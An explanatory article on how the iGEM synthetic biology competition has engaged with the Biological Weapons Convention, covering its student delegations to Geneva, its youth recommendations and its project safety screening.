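# The iGEM Foundation at the Biological Weapons Convention

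## The treaty, its meetings and how iGEM came to them

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the international treaty that bans biological weapons. The iGEM Foundation is a non-profit that runs the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), the largest international student competition in synthetic biology, a field that applies engineering methods to living cells. Since the 2010s, students, alumni and staff from the iGEM community have gone to Geneva, where the treaty's member countries meet, to speak to diplomats and hold their own talks. They attend as observers. Only countries can join the treaty, and only its members can take decisions under it.

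### What the treaty bans and what it leaves unchecked

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 members, or States Parties, in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a total of 190. The UN figure is safer because UNODA names every country still outside the treaty, and *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also gives 189.

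Under the ban in Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, or the equipment to deliver them as weapons. The article doesn't list forbidden germs. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) stress in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that the ban depends on purpose rather than on particular things or amounts. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, for example, but growing more than any vaccine work could explain would break the treaty. This wording lets the ban cover organisms that nobody could have built in 1972. It also makes cheating hard to spot, because much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials and tools can serve peaceful and harmful ends.

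Two other articles matter for a student competition. Article IV obliges each State Party to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory. The treaty does not apply directly inside a country, so the ban reaches a university laboratory through laws or rules that each member has to pass. Article X calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and for members to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. Some governments care about this article at least as much as about the ban. Littlewood and Lentzos write that Iran treats technology transfer as the dominant issue and sanctions as its main target. iGEM gives genetic parts and training to students around the world, so Article X is as relevant to it as Article I.

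The BWC has no routine inspections or other standing system for verifying that countries comply. A State Party that suspects a violation can raise it with the other country or ask the UN Security Council to investigate (United Nations, 2025). States Parties negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. Under a more limited arrangement, members agreed in 1986 to submit yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but many never do. A record number reported in 2010, which was still less than half of the membership, according to BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The 2010 Meeting of States Parties* (2010), a set of daily reports that Richard Guthrie wrote from the conference rooms. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns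 against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told States Parties that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance and has no permanent body to assess new science.

### The cycle of meetings

Because no large organisation supports the treaty, most of its work happens in meetings at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. These meetings have four formats.

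| Format | Purpose | When it has run |
|---|---|---|
| Review Conference | Reviews the whole treaty and sets the work for the years ahead | About every five years; the ninth met in November and December 2022, and the tenth is due in 2027 |
| Meeting of States Parties | Annual meeting between Review Conferences | From 2003 |
| Meeting of Experts | Technical discussion that informs the Meeting of States Parties | Once a year in the programmes of 2003–2015; five a year in the programme of 2018–2020 |
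| Working Group | Drafts recommendations for strengthening the treaty | From 2023, reporting to the 2027 Review Conference |

All of these meetings work by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a text. The 2006 Review Conference agreed on a final document, but Guthrie writes that it did so only by keeping some subjects, above all verification, off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that a committee met 11 times that year to go through the treaty article by article and ended without agreement. An outside group's proposal can therefore fail if one delegation refuses it, even when many others support it.

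The 2001 Review Conference broke off in disagreement, and when it resumed in 2002 it settled for a series of annual meetings to discuss chosen topics and promote common understanding and effective action on them. From 2012 to 2015 one of the standing topics was the science and technology review, in which members looked at advances that could help or harm the ban. *Advances in enabling technologies* (2012), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit for that topic, covered technologies that include fast machines for reading and writing DNA, which are everyday tools of synthetic biology.

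The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on what should come next and left the question to the following year's meeting. The Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017) records the agreement reached there, which provided for twelve days of meetings a year, eight of them for five Meetings of Experts. The second of these, MX2, had two days for science and technology. Its agenda included genome editing in 2018, as well as biosecurity education and a voluntary code of conduct for biologists. MX2 was the part of the programme closest to iGEM's work. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the 2020 meetings several times and pushed the Ninth Review Conference from 2021 to the end of 2022.

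That conference set up the Working Group. Its mandate is to find "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include scientific developments as well as compliance and verification, which the members had kept off the agenda for two decades. The members gave it 60 days, spread over four years. At its first session, in March 2023, it set aside ten of those days for compliance and verification and eight for science and technology. It also has to design two new mechanisms, one to review science and one to support cooperation under Article X. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, the group had made progress on the science mechanism by the end of its ninth and penultimate session, in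 August 2026, but remained split over controls on transfers of technology, with five negotiating days left. Guterres addressed this Working Group in December.

A small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), administers all this. It is part of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs but answers to the States Parties. In 2012 its deputy head, Piers Millett, told an audience of amateur biologists that the unit had three people for the whole treaty and that their job was to help states help themselves.

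### What an outside organisation may do

Rule 44 of the conference's rules of procedure sets out who may attend without being a member. Countries that have signed but not ratified can take part in discussions but not in decisions. Other countries and international bodies can come as observers. Paragraph 5 covers non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and research institutes, which may sit in on open sessions but may not negotiate or vote. Thirty-three of them attended the Meeting of States Parties in 2017, and 48 attended the Review Conference in 2022.

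NGOs can speak at the meetings, but outside the formal debate. In December 2010, after the countries and one international organisation had made their statements, the meeting moved into an informal session and heard twelve NGO speakers, most of them from universities, research centres and disarmament groups. NGOs can also hold side events, which are talks or panels outside the official sessions. UNODA listed nine side events for that week, all in the same room, either at nine in the morning or over lunch. The hosts included the University of Bradford and the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Side events have no formal status in the negotiations, and delegates come only if the subject or the other people attending interest them.

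Outsiders have some reason to attend. NTI points out that many delegations are short of staff and expertise, and that outsiders can explain technical developments in terms a diplomat can act on. NTI is itself an NGO with a stake in being heard, but its point about staffing is hard to dispute, since the treaty's own secretariat once had three staff.

### The competition

iGEM grew out of a workshop for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It became a competition in 2004, with five teams. By 2009 there were 112, according to iGEM's own table, and in 2012 about 170 teams came from 34 countries, as Basken (2012), in *Undergraduate Synthetic-Biology Contest Mixes Fun With Serious Warnings*, reported for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. In 2026 some 5,000 students in hundreds of teams took part and met in Paris for the final event, the Jamboree. The figure comes from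 Salisbury, in *Synthetic Biology's Global Competition Crowns Winners*, a newsletter writer who discloses having worked with several of the scientists involved.

People who worry about weapons took an interest in iGEM because of how the competition worked in its early years. At the start of the summer, each team received a kit of BioBricks, stretches of DNA with defined structures and functions that fit together in a standard way. The students worked at their own universities, combined these parts with new ones they had designed, and tried to make the result work in living cells. They then sent the new parts to a shared collection and described the project on a public website in enough detail for others to repeat it. At the Jamboree, they presented their work to judges, who awarded medals and prizes. Each year's teams build on earlier teams' work. This openness has made iGEM effective at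 training people in the field, and it also makes a growing stock of biological tools and know-how available to anyone.

iGEM rewards laboratory results and, since 2008, has also formally rewarded "human practices", according to its *Human Practices History* (2017). In this work, students consider how their project affects society and how society might affect it. In 2009 a team from Peking University applied human practices to security. It asked 17 biotechnology suppliers whether they would deliver laboratory goods to a home address, found that many would, and sent its suggestions to the Chinese authorities. iGEM's *Security* (2011), a web page for participants, presented the project as a model. The Foundation also runs a safety and security programme, now called the Responsibility Program, which screens projects for risk.

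### The secretariat goes to the students

The first recorded moves came from the treaty's side. In October 2011, UN Geneva's press release *Biosecurity and the Next Generation of Scientists* announced that ISU staff would sit on iGEM's safety committee, brief participants on security and help judge the human practices projects, at the regional competition in Hong Kong that month and at the world championships in November. The Seventh Review Conference was due to open a few weeks later.

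Contact had begun at least two years earlier. UNODA's *Biosecurity and the next generation of scientists*, a longer account from the same season, opens with a session on Halloween, "a Saturday, 31 October", where more than a hundred students discussed how people might misuse the life sciences. The ISU ran the session with the FBI and the US State Department. Of the Jamborees in that period, the date fits only the 2009 event, which ran from 30 October to 2 November according to iGEM's *Jamboree* (2009). UNODA describes the sessions as annual, but 2009 is the earliest with a firm date. In 2010 the ISU also helped iGEM set up a list of safety and security questions that every team had to answer. ISU staff then reviewed the answers and served as judges.

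iGEM's *Security* (2010), a web page for student teams, introduces Millett and the ISU and asks each team to show that it has thought about how others could misuse its work, help draft a code against hostile use, and look up the laws in its own country. The page also warns students that anyone who sets out to do harm with biology "will be breaking international law". This is a simplification, because the BWC binds governments, while individuals answer to the national laws that Article IV requires. The page also suggests that people in iGEM could help "drive their national and even international processes", which is striking given what followed in Geneva.

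Nearly all of this comes from the ISU and iGEM. It is good evidence that the secretariat took part, but much weaker evidence that the students absorbed the message. Basken, an outside reporter, saw an FBI agent address a full hall in 2012. He also met Leung Wai Tak, a student from Hong Kong whose team had briefly considered a bacterium that would destroy cells at body temperature. Leung said that scientists are good people who would do no harm, and that civilians would lack the equipment anyway. When pressed, he acknowledged that some governments might authorise such work, which is what the BWC exists to prevent.

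iGEM's safety committee was also tiny. Millett told the amateur biologists in 2012 that he and Todd Kuiken, of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, had made up two thirds of it, on a very small budget. Meanwhile, he was raising synthetic biology with diplomats. The ISU co-hosted side events on the subject in Geneva in August 2010 (listed by UNODA) and that December, when Millett spoke beside Andrew Hessel and Robert Carlson, two advocates of the field. In the 2012 talk he told the amateur biologists, "I can give you access to the BWC," and said the treaty needed people who knew what biologists could accomplish with few resources.

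Millett later moved from the treaty's staff to iGEM. He worked for the treaty for more than a decade, as deputy head of the ISU and, according to the Wilson Center's *Piers Millett*, as its acting head. He then left the UN to co-found Biosecure, a consultancy, according to The Cipher Brief's *Piers Millet*, and held a fellowship at the Wilson Center. iGEM (2017) lists him as its Director of Safety, and iGEM's *Human Practices Committee* (2018) lists him as Vice President for Safety and Security. The iGEM community thus had a senior officer with first-hand knowledge of the treaty's procedures. He later led a project at the Foundation on verifying the BWC, with a $300,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. EBRC's *Piers Millet*, a biography from a US engineering biology consortium, gives his last title at iGEM as Vice President for Responsibility. He now directs the International Biosecurity and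 Biosafety Initiative for Science.

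## Delegations and side events in Geneva: meeting records and delegates' accounts

Students and alumni came to BWC meetings under iGEM's name at least three times: a team in August 2014, five delegates in December 2017 and ten in November 2022. UN records and Richard Guthrie's daily reports give the dates, titles and speakers, usually in a line or two. The fuller accounts come from the students, their universities and iGEM, who all had reason to present the trips as a success.

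### A student team at the 2014 Meeting of Experts

The first known visit was to the Meeting of Experts of 4–8 August 2014. UNODA lists the University of Calgary iGEM team among those that made statements, alongside governments such as China and the United Kingdom and established groups such as VERTIC, which specialises in treaty verification. According to the University of Calgary's *Student iGEM team heads to international competition in Boston* (2014), four team members went by invitation and gave a talk and a poster presentation. The university does not say who invited them. UNODA does not name iGEM in any of the side events it describes for that week, so the talk was probably the statement on the UN list. No text of the statement has been found.

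The team was working on a test for infections, such as typhoid and meningitis, that doctors in poor countries often mistake for malaria. The students wanted to engineer a bacterium that would change colour when it detected genetic markers of a pathogen in a blood sample. The project suited the meeting well because the agenda covered new science, cooperation under Article X, and Article VII, which provides for help to a country endangered by a breach of the treaty.

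The Calgary iGEM students also write in *Policies & Practices* (2014) that the trip let them show how synthetic biology could solve everyday problems and "dispel some fears and misconceptions" that might harm policy. This is a reasonable aim for young scientists, but it is closer to advocacy for synthetic biology than to work on the weapons ban. Only the diplomats could confirm whether the trip had eased their fears.

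The university puts the audience at "170 countries", which is close to the treaty's whole membership at the time. CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), a later set of Guthrie's daily reports, gives 165 members in 2011 and 177 in 2016. The university's figure therefore probably counts the treaty's members, not all of which would have had someone in the room. The university also reported in late October that Canadian and American officials, including the FBI, hoped the team would present again that November.

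### The 2017 delegation

iGEM dates its delegate programme, which takes former competitors to international policy meetings, to 2016. The date may well be right for the programme, but the Calgary students had reached Geneva two years earlier. iGEM's own history contains a plainer mistake. Boldrini, in *Future leaders of synthetic biology bring their unique voices*, an article for iGEM's Responsibility Program, writes that iGEM delegates took part in Review Conferences in 2017 and 2022. The Eighth Review Conference had in fact ended on 25 November 2016, as Guthrie notes in BWPP's *Return to Geneva* (2017). The delegates of December 2017 attended a Meeting of States Parties, which had the narrower job of agreeing on a work programme.

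iGEM held a side event over lunch on the opening day, Monday 4 December. UNODA gives its title as "Safeguarding Advanced Biotechnologies in Practice: The iGEM Safety and Security Program", and Guthrie's report on the day confirms it. The agenda from iGEM began with an introduction to the Foundation and its safety programme. Each delegate then spoke about their time in iGEM and how it related to biosafety, and the session ended with questions. Malaysia and the United States had an event in the same two hours. It was a busy day, on which 52 countries made statements and Guthrie's report ran out of printed copies. But neither he nor the UN recorded how many people came to hear iGEM.

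Chris Isaac, a master's student in biochemistry and one of the five delegates, described the event in the University of Lethbridge's *U of L student joins iGEM delegation*. The five sat in on the plenary sessions and spoke to diplomats over lunch. Isaac called the reception "very warm" and the questions thoughtful. His account is believable, but diplomats who chose to spend their lunch break hearing students talk about biosecurity were probably a friendly audience.

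Isaac had also brought a concern from the laboratory. The Lethbridge team had been developing a cell-free system, which uses the molecular machinery of cells without the living cells, to make synthetic biology more widely available. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each request and refuse sequences that closely match those of dangerous toxins. The students realized that a cell-free system that read DNA by a different genetic code might get around this security check. Isaac said that the risk was still theoretical but that the tools would soon be available.

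This is a good example of what a young synthetic biologist can offer a diplomat, because Isaac's team had encountered the problem in its own work. However, the meeting had little power to act on the warning, because companies do the screening and any rules on it would have to come from national governments.

### From iGEM's own events to a youth coalition

No iGEM delegation or side event is known from the 2018 and 2019 meetings. This is surprising because the expert meeting on science and technology (MX2) took place in both years.

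iGEM reappears in 2021, when the delayed 2020 meetings finally took place, as one of several hosts of two online side events. The first, on 2 September, was about involving young people in responsible innovation under the treaty. NTI hosted it with iGEM, UNODA, the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in the United States. Isaac was one of the two moderators, but by then he worked for NTI and appeared on its behalf. The second event, on 22 November, ended with the announcement of a Youth Declaration for Biosecurity, according to IFBA's *Mobilizing Youth to Strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention*.

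iGEM did not write that declaration. It came out of a UN workshop for 29 young scientists from the Global South, held earlier in 2021. UNODA reports that a core group from the workshop drafted the text under its guidance, and that other youth initiatives then discussed and endorsed it. iGEM helped to launch the result.

In 2017 iGEM had come to explain how it kept its own competition safe, but by 2021 it was part of a coalition asking for young people to have a larger role in the treaty. The coalition included UNODA, the office that houses the treaty's secretariat, so a place on the programme of side events did not show that governments had asked to hear from these groups.

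### The 2022 delegation and the youth recommendations

iGEM's largest delegation went to the Ninth Review Conference, which opened on 28 November 2022. Boldrini names ten delegates, who came from Bangladesh, Guatemala, India, Kazakhstan, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. They helped to draft a set of Youth Recommendations for the conference. The work took place in the Youth for Biosecurity Network, whose members, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security Experts Attend Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2022), included iGEM, NTI, UNODA, the Center itself and the funder Open Philanthropy.

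The network presented the recommendations on 30 November, at a side event from nine to ten in the morning. UNODA lists iGEM among the six organisers. At the same hour Russia was presenting its plan for a scientific advisory committee, so a diplomat with an interest in science had to choose between the two. The NGO statements followed later that morning. CBW Events list a joint statement and then twelve individual organisations, and iGEM is not one of the twelve. (The *Joint NGO Statement* (2022) spoke for 17 organisations and 87 experts.)

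The best guide to what the young people asked for is a later youth report. Sasi Kumar, Chinchilla-Adell, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections and a Call for Action*, look back on the 2022 recommendations and on a second set from 2024. By their account, the earlier texts:

- stressed the risks of emerging technologies and the need for ethical rules to govern them;
- separated compliance (whether a country keeps to the treaty) from verification (how others check);
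- proposed to build up verification in phases, starting with measures that make countries' activities more transparent;
- called for a permanent decision-making body in which people outside government would have a say;
- sought commitments to youth representation and regional networks for training.

Sasi Kumar and colleagues mostly treat the two sets as one. Only the proposals on verification are dated 2022, so some of the other requests may have been made in 2024.

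UNODA's *Youth for Biosecurity Initiative* lists the 2021 Youth Declaration, the 2022 recommendations and the 2024 recommendations as three separate documents, and names the iGEM competition among the partners that helped to launch them. iGEM's delegates helped to write the 2022 recommendations, but the UN's own trainees wrote the 2021 declaration.

Governments produced a third document in the same period. "Engaging the Next Generation in Global Biosecurity", working paper 49 of the Review Conference, contains proposals for strengthening youth participation in the treaty. UNODA lists Kenya and Panama as its sponsors, but Kenya said in its *Statement at the General Debate of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) that Pakistan had joined them. Pakistan may have withdrawn, or Kenya may have announced its sponsorship too early. Unlike the youth recommendations, a working paper is an official conference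 document, and other delegations can draw on it when they negotiate the final text.

The youth side event probably did not prompt this paper, because Kenya said on 29 November that it had already submitted it, and the event took place the next morning. Earlier contact with the students is possible. That March, an iGEM representative spoke at an online event on youth and the treaty that UNODA and Kenya's science commission had organised for 150 young people. In its statement, however, Kenya justified the proposal by citing UN resolutions on youth and peace, and it mentioned neither iGEM nor the youth recommendations.

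### What the 2022 delegates made of it

iGEM published short reflections from all ten delegates, and some are franker than one would expect in a promotional article. Abhay Menon, from India, "found the lack of scientific talks surprising" and thought that countries could learn from one another if they discussed the science behind new methods of disease surveillance. Mary Elizabeth Adler, from the United States, had not expected the proceedings to be so improvised. Gurpreet Dhaliwal, from the United Kingdom, recalled that the youth delegates shared some frustration at how difficult diplomacy could be, and came away thinking it more important than ever.

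Menon's complaint is partly about the type of meeting. The side events included some science, such as a hands-on exercise for policymakers on the day of the youth event. But a Review Conference has to produce an agreed document. In his reports for CBW Events, Guthrie similarly criticizes the tendency of arguments over wording to crowd out discussion of the issues. A student at one of the earlier Meetings of Experts would have heard much more science.

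Other delegates wrote about what they had gained. Adler met an unusual number of people who had moved from laboratory science towards international security. Malika Vassilova, from Kazakhstan, called the knowledge and contacts life-changing. Alex Kyabarongo, from Uganda, claimed to have helped "shape" the treaty's future. The comments on learning are credible because the delegates were describing their own experience. Kyabarongo's claim is about an effect on other people, so it would need support from someone in a government delegation.

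### Alumni in other delegations

No iGEM delegation is known to have attended the Working Group's sessions from 2023 to 2026. In those years, iGEM alumni came to Geneva through other organisations. Neha Suresh came with NTI's youth delegation in 2023. Shreyash Pramod Borkar, one of the ten iGEM delegates of 2022, helped write the youth report of December 2025, which participants in NTI's delegation and a UN fellowship drafted in Geneva during the Working Group's seventh session. NTI chose its delegates from early-career applicants aged 18 to 35 and supported their travel, according to NTI's *2025 Next Generation Biosecurity Delegation Application* (2025). iGEM can fairly claim to have introduced Borkar to the treaty, but NTI and UNODA organised the later work.

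iGEM has kept a formal link to this activity as a partner in NTI's annual essay competition, the Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition. In 2021 NTI named only one partner, a network of young professionals in global health security. iGEM had joined by the sixth round, and NTI names it again for the seventh, in 2023, which asked how to build security into new biotechnology from the start. It was also a partner in the ninth round, in 2025, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. What a partner contributes is unclear, and NTI is the competition's main organiser.

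Entrants in the 2025 round had to say how they would define a biological weapon today. Borkar, Sriram Kumar and Kaitlyn Connors won. According to NTI's summary, their paper argues that the treaty should also cover microbes that eat away at materials and biological threats that work through computer systems. NTI and UNODA scheduled a presentation by the winners at a side event in Geneva on 12 December. Kumar and Connors also worked on the science chapter of that month's youth report, which similarly urges States Parties to bring agents that damage infrastructure under the treaty's definitions.

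Governments may well answer that the treaty needs no such change. Article I's ban depends on purpose, so it arguably covers a microbe grown to destroy a bridge. According to CBW Events, when the 2022 conference discussed the article's scope, many delegations thought the existing language already covered all scientific developments.

UNODA's Youth for Biosecurity Initiative has reached more people than iGEM's delegations. It began in 2019 with European Union funding, and UNODA counts over 120 participants from 99 countries, whereas iGEM's delegations of 2017 and 2022 had 15 places between them. The initiative selects young scientists from the Global South and since 2023 has combined online training with a visit to Geneva. UNODA's *Young Women Active in Biosecurity Participate in Fellowship Programme* (2025) describes a special edition for ten women scientists in December 2025. iGEM's advantage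 is that its delegates have already built something with synthetic biology and had to think about its risks, as Isaac had. But the UN initiative also recruits working scientists, so the difference is one of degree.

### Whether the visits changed any decision

iGEM's delegates almost certainly attended these meetings and had access to diplomats, and several of them clearly learned from the experience. No record connects a decision by the States Parties to anything the delegates said or wrote.

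The most important result of the 2022 conference was the Working Group, which originated with governments. CBW Events trace the idea to a proposal that the United States made at the 2021 meeting. Canada and the Netherlands had put forward text for an expert group before the conference opened, and so before the young people presented their recommendations. On the afternoon of Friday 2 December, everyone who did not represent a State Party had to leave the room during discussion of the part of the final document that would set future work. Students could still speak to diplomats in the corridors, and those conversations might have mattered without being recorded. The lack of a record therefore doesn't prove that the students had no influence, but it gives no reason to assume that they did.

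Some of the participants' own evidence suggests agreement more than persuasion. Ying-Chiang Lee, an iGEM delegate from the United States, was encouraged to hear some countries announce that they were already doing what the youth recommendations proposed, but those countries cannot have got the idea from the recommendations. Sasi Kumar and colleagues write that later proposals by States Parties "echoed" or "mirrored" youth positions on verification and new technology. But governments had been arguing over verification since before most of these delegates were born, and the resemblance doesn't establish that the youth positions led to the later proposals.

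Youth representation would be a better test because far fewer governments were pressing for it. Three years after the Kenyan paper and the youth recommendations, Sasi Kumar and colleagues found that explicit commitments on it "remain absent". They asked again, this time for reserved places on national delegations and scientific advisory bodies, and for a Youth Rapporteur to speak at plenary sessions.

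## What iGEM's safety programme shows about scientists upholding the ban

iGEM's claim to matter to the treaty rests partly on its visits to Geneva and partly on its competition, where it has to judge each year whether hundreds of student projects are safe to carry out. Piers Millett, who ran this work, set out the claim in a 2019 blog post, *iGEM contributions to international policy processes*. Millett wrote that the community had learned a great deal about "what works and what doesn't" and was sharing it with the people who set the rules. The post says it had done so at the BWC, the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials useful for making biological weapons.

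### Scientists as a line of defence

Millett's post rests on a broader argument that governments cannot watch every laboratory, so the ban depends partly on whether scientists recognise misuse and refuse to take part. Students who learn early to ask how others could misuse their work should still have the habit when they run their own laboratories.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NGO Statement* (2018) made a similar argument to States Parties without mentioning iGEM. It argued that scientists are often "the first line of defense" because much advanced research happens outside direct government oversight. Many scientists don't know they have this role. The treaty took effect before many of them entered their fields, and after decades of peaceful progress, many are unfamiliar with the idea of deliberate misuse. The day before the meeting opened, the Center had launched a yearly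 forum in Geneva for scientists and delegates to address this problem.

In *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*, a set of slides in UNODA's document library, iGEM liaison officer Yuhan Bao explains why rules alone are not enough. Bao writes that awareness and compliance are essential for dealing with ordinary laboratory hazards, but that dual use also requires scientists to reflect on where their research and its products might lead. Many lack the motivation or skill to do this, and Bao presents iGEM's programme as one way to supply both.

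iGEM's safety programme fits the treaty fairly well. When the 2016 Review Conference considered how members carry out the ban at home, it agreed on the value of training, codes of conduct and a "culture of responsibility" among biologists. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* places iGEM's project reviews beside the ethics codes of amateur biologists and the States Parties' own interest in a code of conduct. iGEM's rules have more force than most codes, since a team that breaks them can lose its place in the competition. But they are not a national measure in the sense of Article IV, because no government adopted them, and they add to local law without replacing it. David Gillum, a biosafety specialist who joined iGEM's safety committee in 2015, says the rules are needed because there are no international rules for synthetic biology and an international competition needs rules that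 are fair across countries.

### How iGEM screens a project

Screening starts with the choice of organism. iGEM keeps a White List of organisms and parts that teams may use without asking. Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups, from group 1, which is unlikely to make a healthy adult ill, to group 4, the most dangerous. Under the *White List* (2018), teams could freely use group 1 microbes such as baker's yeast. They could not use whole organisms from group 3 or anything from group 4. For anything else off the list, a team had to submit a Check-In form and wait for approval. iGEM also forbids teams to release their work outside the laboratory.

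Each team also submits two versions of a general safety form. In 2021 the first was due on 25 June and the final one, signed by a senior scientist, on 1 October. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021) encouraged students to complete the forms themselves instead of leaving them to their instructors, which makes sense if the forms are meant to teach students as well as to check their work.

*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an article in *The Nonproliferation Review* by people inside the programme, describes how projects are then checked. One commercial partner gets certified biorisk professionals to read the projects for hazards that the students have missed. Another runs the DNA parts through screening software. Serious concerns go to the Safety and Security Committee, whose volunteer members include current and former regulators from around the world. Slides by iGEM (2020), which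 the UN's disarmament research institute hosts, give this committee "the ultimate say on safety issues". Peers can raise further questions at the Jamboree. A team that falls short may be disqualified and reported to its university. Good safety work counts towards medals and can win a special award.

Much of this depends on what the teams disclose. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge in *iGEM and Gene Drives* (2022) that many teams don't know the rules or don't follow them, so iGEM asks about the same risks in several ways. The workload is also growing. Gillum wrote in 2019 that the reviews were becoming more complex and that events like iGEM needed more biosafety professionals. Bao counts 353 teams in 2019 and 397 in 2023, and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026) gives more than 400 for 2025.

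### The gene drive that the reviewers missed

The most useful account of the system describes a failure involving a gene drive, a genetic change engineered to be inherited by more offspring than usual so that it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against invasive species and disease-carrying insects, but the effects of an accident could cross borders and last for generations.

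iGEM's safety advisers discussed gene drives in September 2015 and assumed they had several years to write a policy. They had less than one. In October 2016 a team from the University of Minnesota arrived at the Jamboree with an attempt at a gene drive in yeast, 11 months after a key paper had shown that one could work there. Only then did iGEM realise what the project was. The students had got some of the components to work but had not made a functional drive. They had also planned a second drive to reverse the first, and had thought about the ethics. Leading researchers did not consider the project dangerous, but iGEM classed it as a near miss.

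According to Millett and colleagues, iGEM's screening looked for pathogens, parts from pathogens, invasive species and anything under export control, and the project got through with none of these. The professional who read the team's safety form did not flag it. The university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives, and nobody had told it about this one.

Committee members drafted a policy at the same Jamboree, and iGEM published it in February 2017. It bars gene drives unless the committee makes an exception. To get one, a team must show that its work is safe and contained, follow published safeguards, and discuss its plans with an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator. Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee found that none of the six projects involved one. iGEM then clarified its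 definition for the 2019 season.

iGEM went from problem to published rule in four months, which would be quick for a government. The rule's effect is harder to judge. By 2022 no team had declared a gene drive under the new definition, and Millett and colleagues write that nobody had done such research in the competition since 2016. They suggest that the extra paperwork may put teams off. A team may also have again failed to recognise or report that it was working on a gene drive, although iGEM now has more ways to notice.

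The reason for the miss matters to the BWC because Article I has no list of forbidden germs, while the people who check laboratories work largely from lists of known dangers, which can't include new ones. Programme staff and advisers had already drawn a similar lesson in a 2019 paper in *Applied Biosafety*, which the *Nonproliferation Review* article quotes. They proposed widening the meaning of "biohazard" from pathogens and toxins to any biological component that can make a living system unsafe.

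### An export rule that nobody could interpret

A 2018 case shows how iGEM can help people who write rules. Early in the season, a European team asked to use a genetic part from a disease-causing bacterium on the Australia Group's control list. The students wanted it for a harmless purpose, to help engineered cells secrete proteins. A Canadian company sold the part already built into a safe laboratory strain.

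The safety question was fairly simple. The university's biosafety committee and iGEM's own committee looked at the planned precautions and approved the work. It was much harder to find out whether the part needed an export licence to leave Canada.

The team's Check-In form named a different bacterium from the one in its original request. The students confirmed that they wanted the part from an unlisted close relative of the listed bacterium. However, the controls also cover genes "specific to any listed bacterium or fungus" that could make an organism more harmful. iGEM's reviewers found that the part did the same job in both bacteria and probably had a very similar DNA sequence, so it was unclear whether the part was "specific" to the listed one.

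Experts from Canada's public health agency, who sit on the committee, consulted colleagues in the foreign ministry about the question and concluded that the answer was unclear. The company could apply for a licence, or the team could ask for an official opinion, but either might take longer than the competition lasted. The students eventually found a supplier within the European Union, so the part never had to cross an export border. This let them continue their project, but left the question unresolved.

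Millett took the case to the Australia Group, first to its chair and then to its technical experts on new technologies. In the 2019 post, Millett recalls giving them "specific insights" into how to make the rules more relevant to synthetic biology. The article argues that controls should depend on what a gene does instead of which species it came from. It also concedes that regulators would have to decide which functions to control and how far to trust computer predictions of them.

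This is the best evidence that practitioners have something to teach rule-makers. A user had tried to obey a rule, and specialists in one of the Australia Group's member countries could not say what it required. The briefing did not produce a quick change, though. The February 2020 control list, which the article quotes, still contained the word "specific". The Australia Group is also separate from the BWC, whose members might be less receptive than export officials to such a case because they are divided over controls on technology transfer.

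iGEM has continued to bring its work to officials. In 2024 it held a Responsibility Conference with the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, at which people from governments and international organisations led sessions, according to iGEM's *Thank you for another record-breaking year* (2024).

### What the students learn

One good example supports the other half of the argument, that students absorb the norm. In 2018 a team from Bielefeld in Germany planned to engineer bacteria that would break down electronic waste and recover the metals. The students realised that someone could also use such bacteria to damage working electronics. The design would have made a poor weapon, but they dropped it and turned to recovering metal from mine water. Borkar, Kumar and Connors argued in their prize-winning 2025 paper that the treaty should cover this kind of risk.

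No reviewer had to stop the Bielefeld team. The article attributes the team's alertness to earlier teams at the same university, which had worked on dual use and passed on their interest, as ought to happen with a norm. The Lethbridge students whose concern Chris Isaac took to Geneva acted in a similar spirit and worked with the DNA-synthesis industry's consortium to strengthen its screening.

The same Bielefeld students then surveyed their peers and received 249 responses from 39 countries, 86 universities and 63 iGEM teams. Of the respondents, 61 per cent did not know what "dual use" meant, 60 per cent did not know whom to ask about a concern, and 78 per cent wanted more teaching on the subject at university. These are poor figures for a community that presents itself as a model, even though the respondents were mostly students and some may have been new to the competition. In response,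 the team created teaching slides, which several professors adopted, and a badge for other teams that used the slides to check their own projects.

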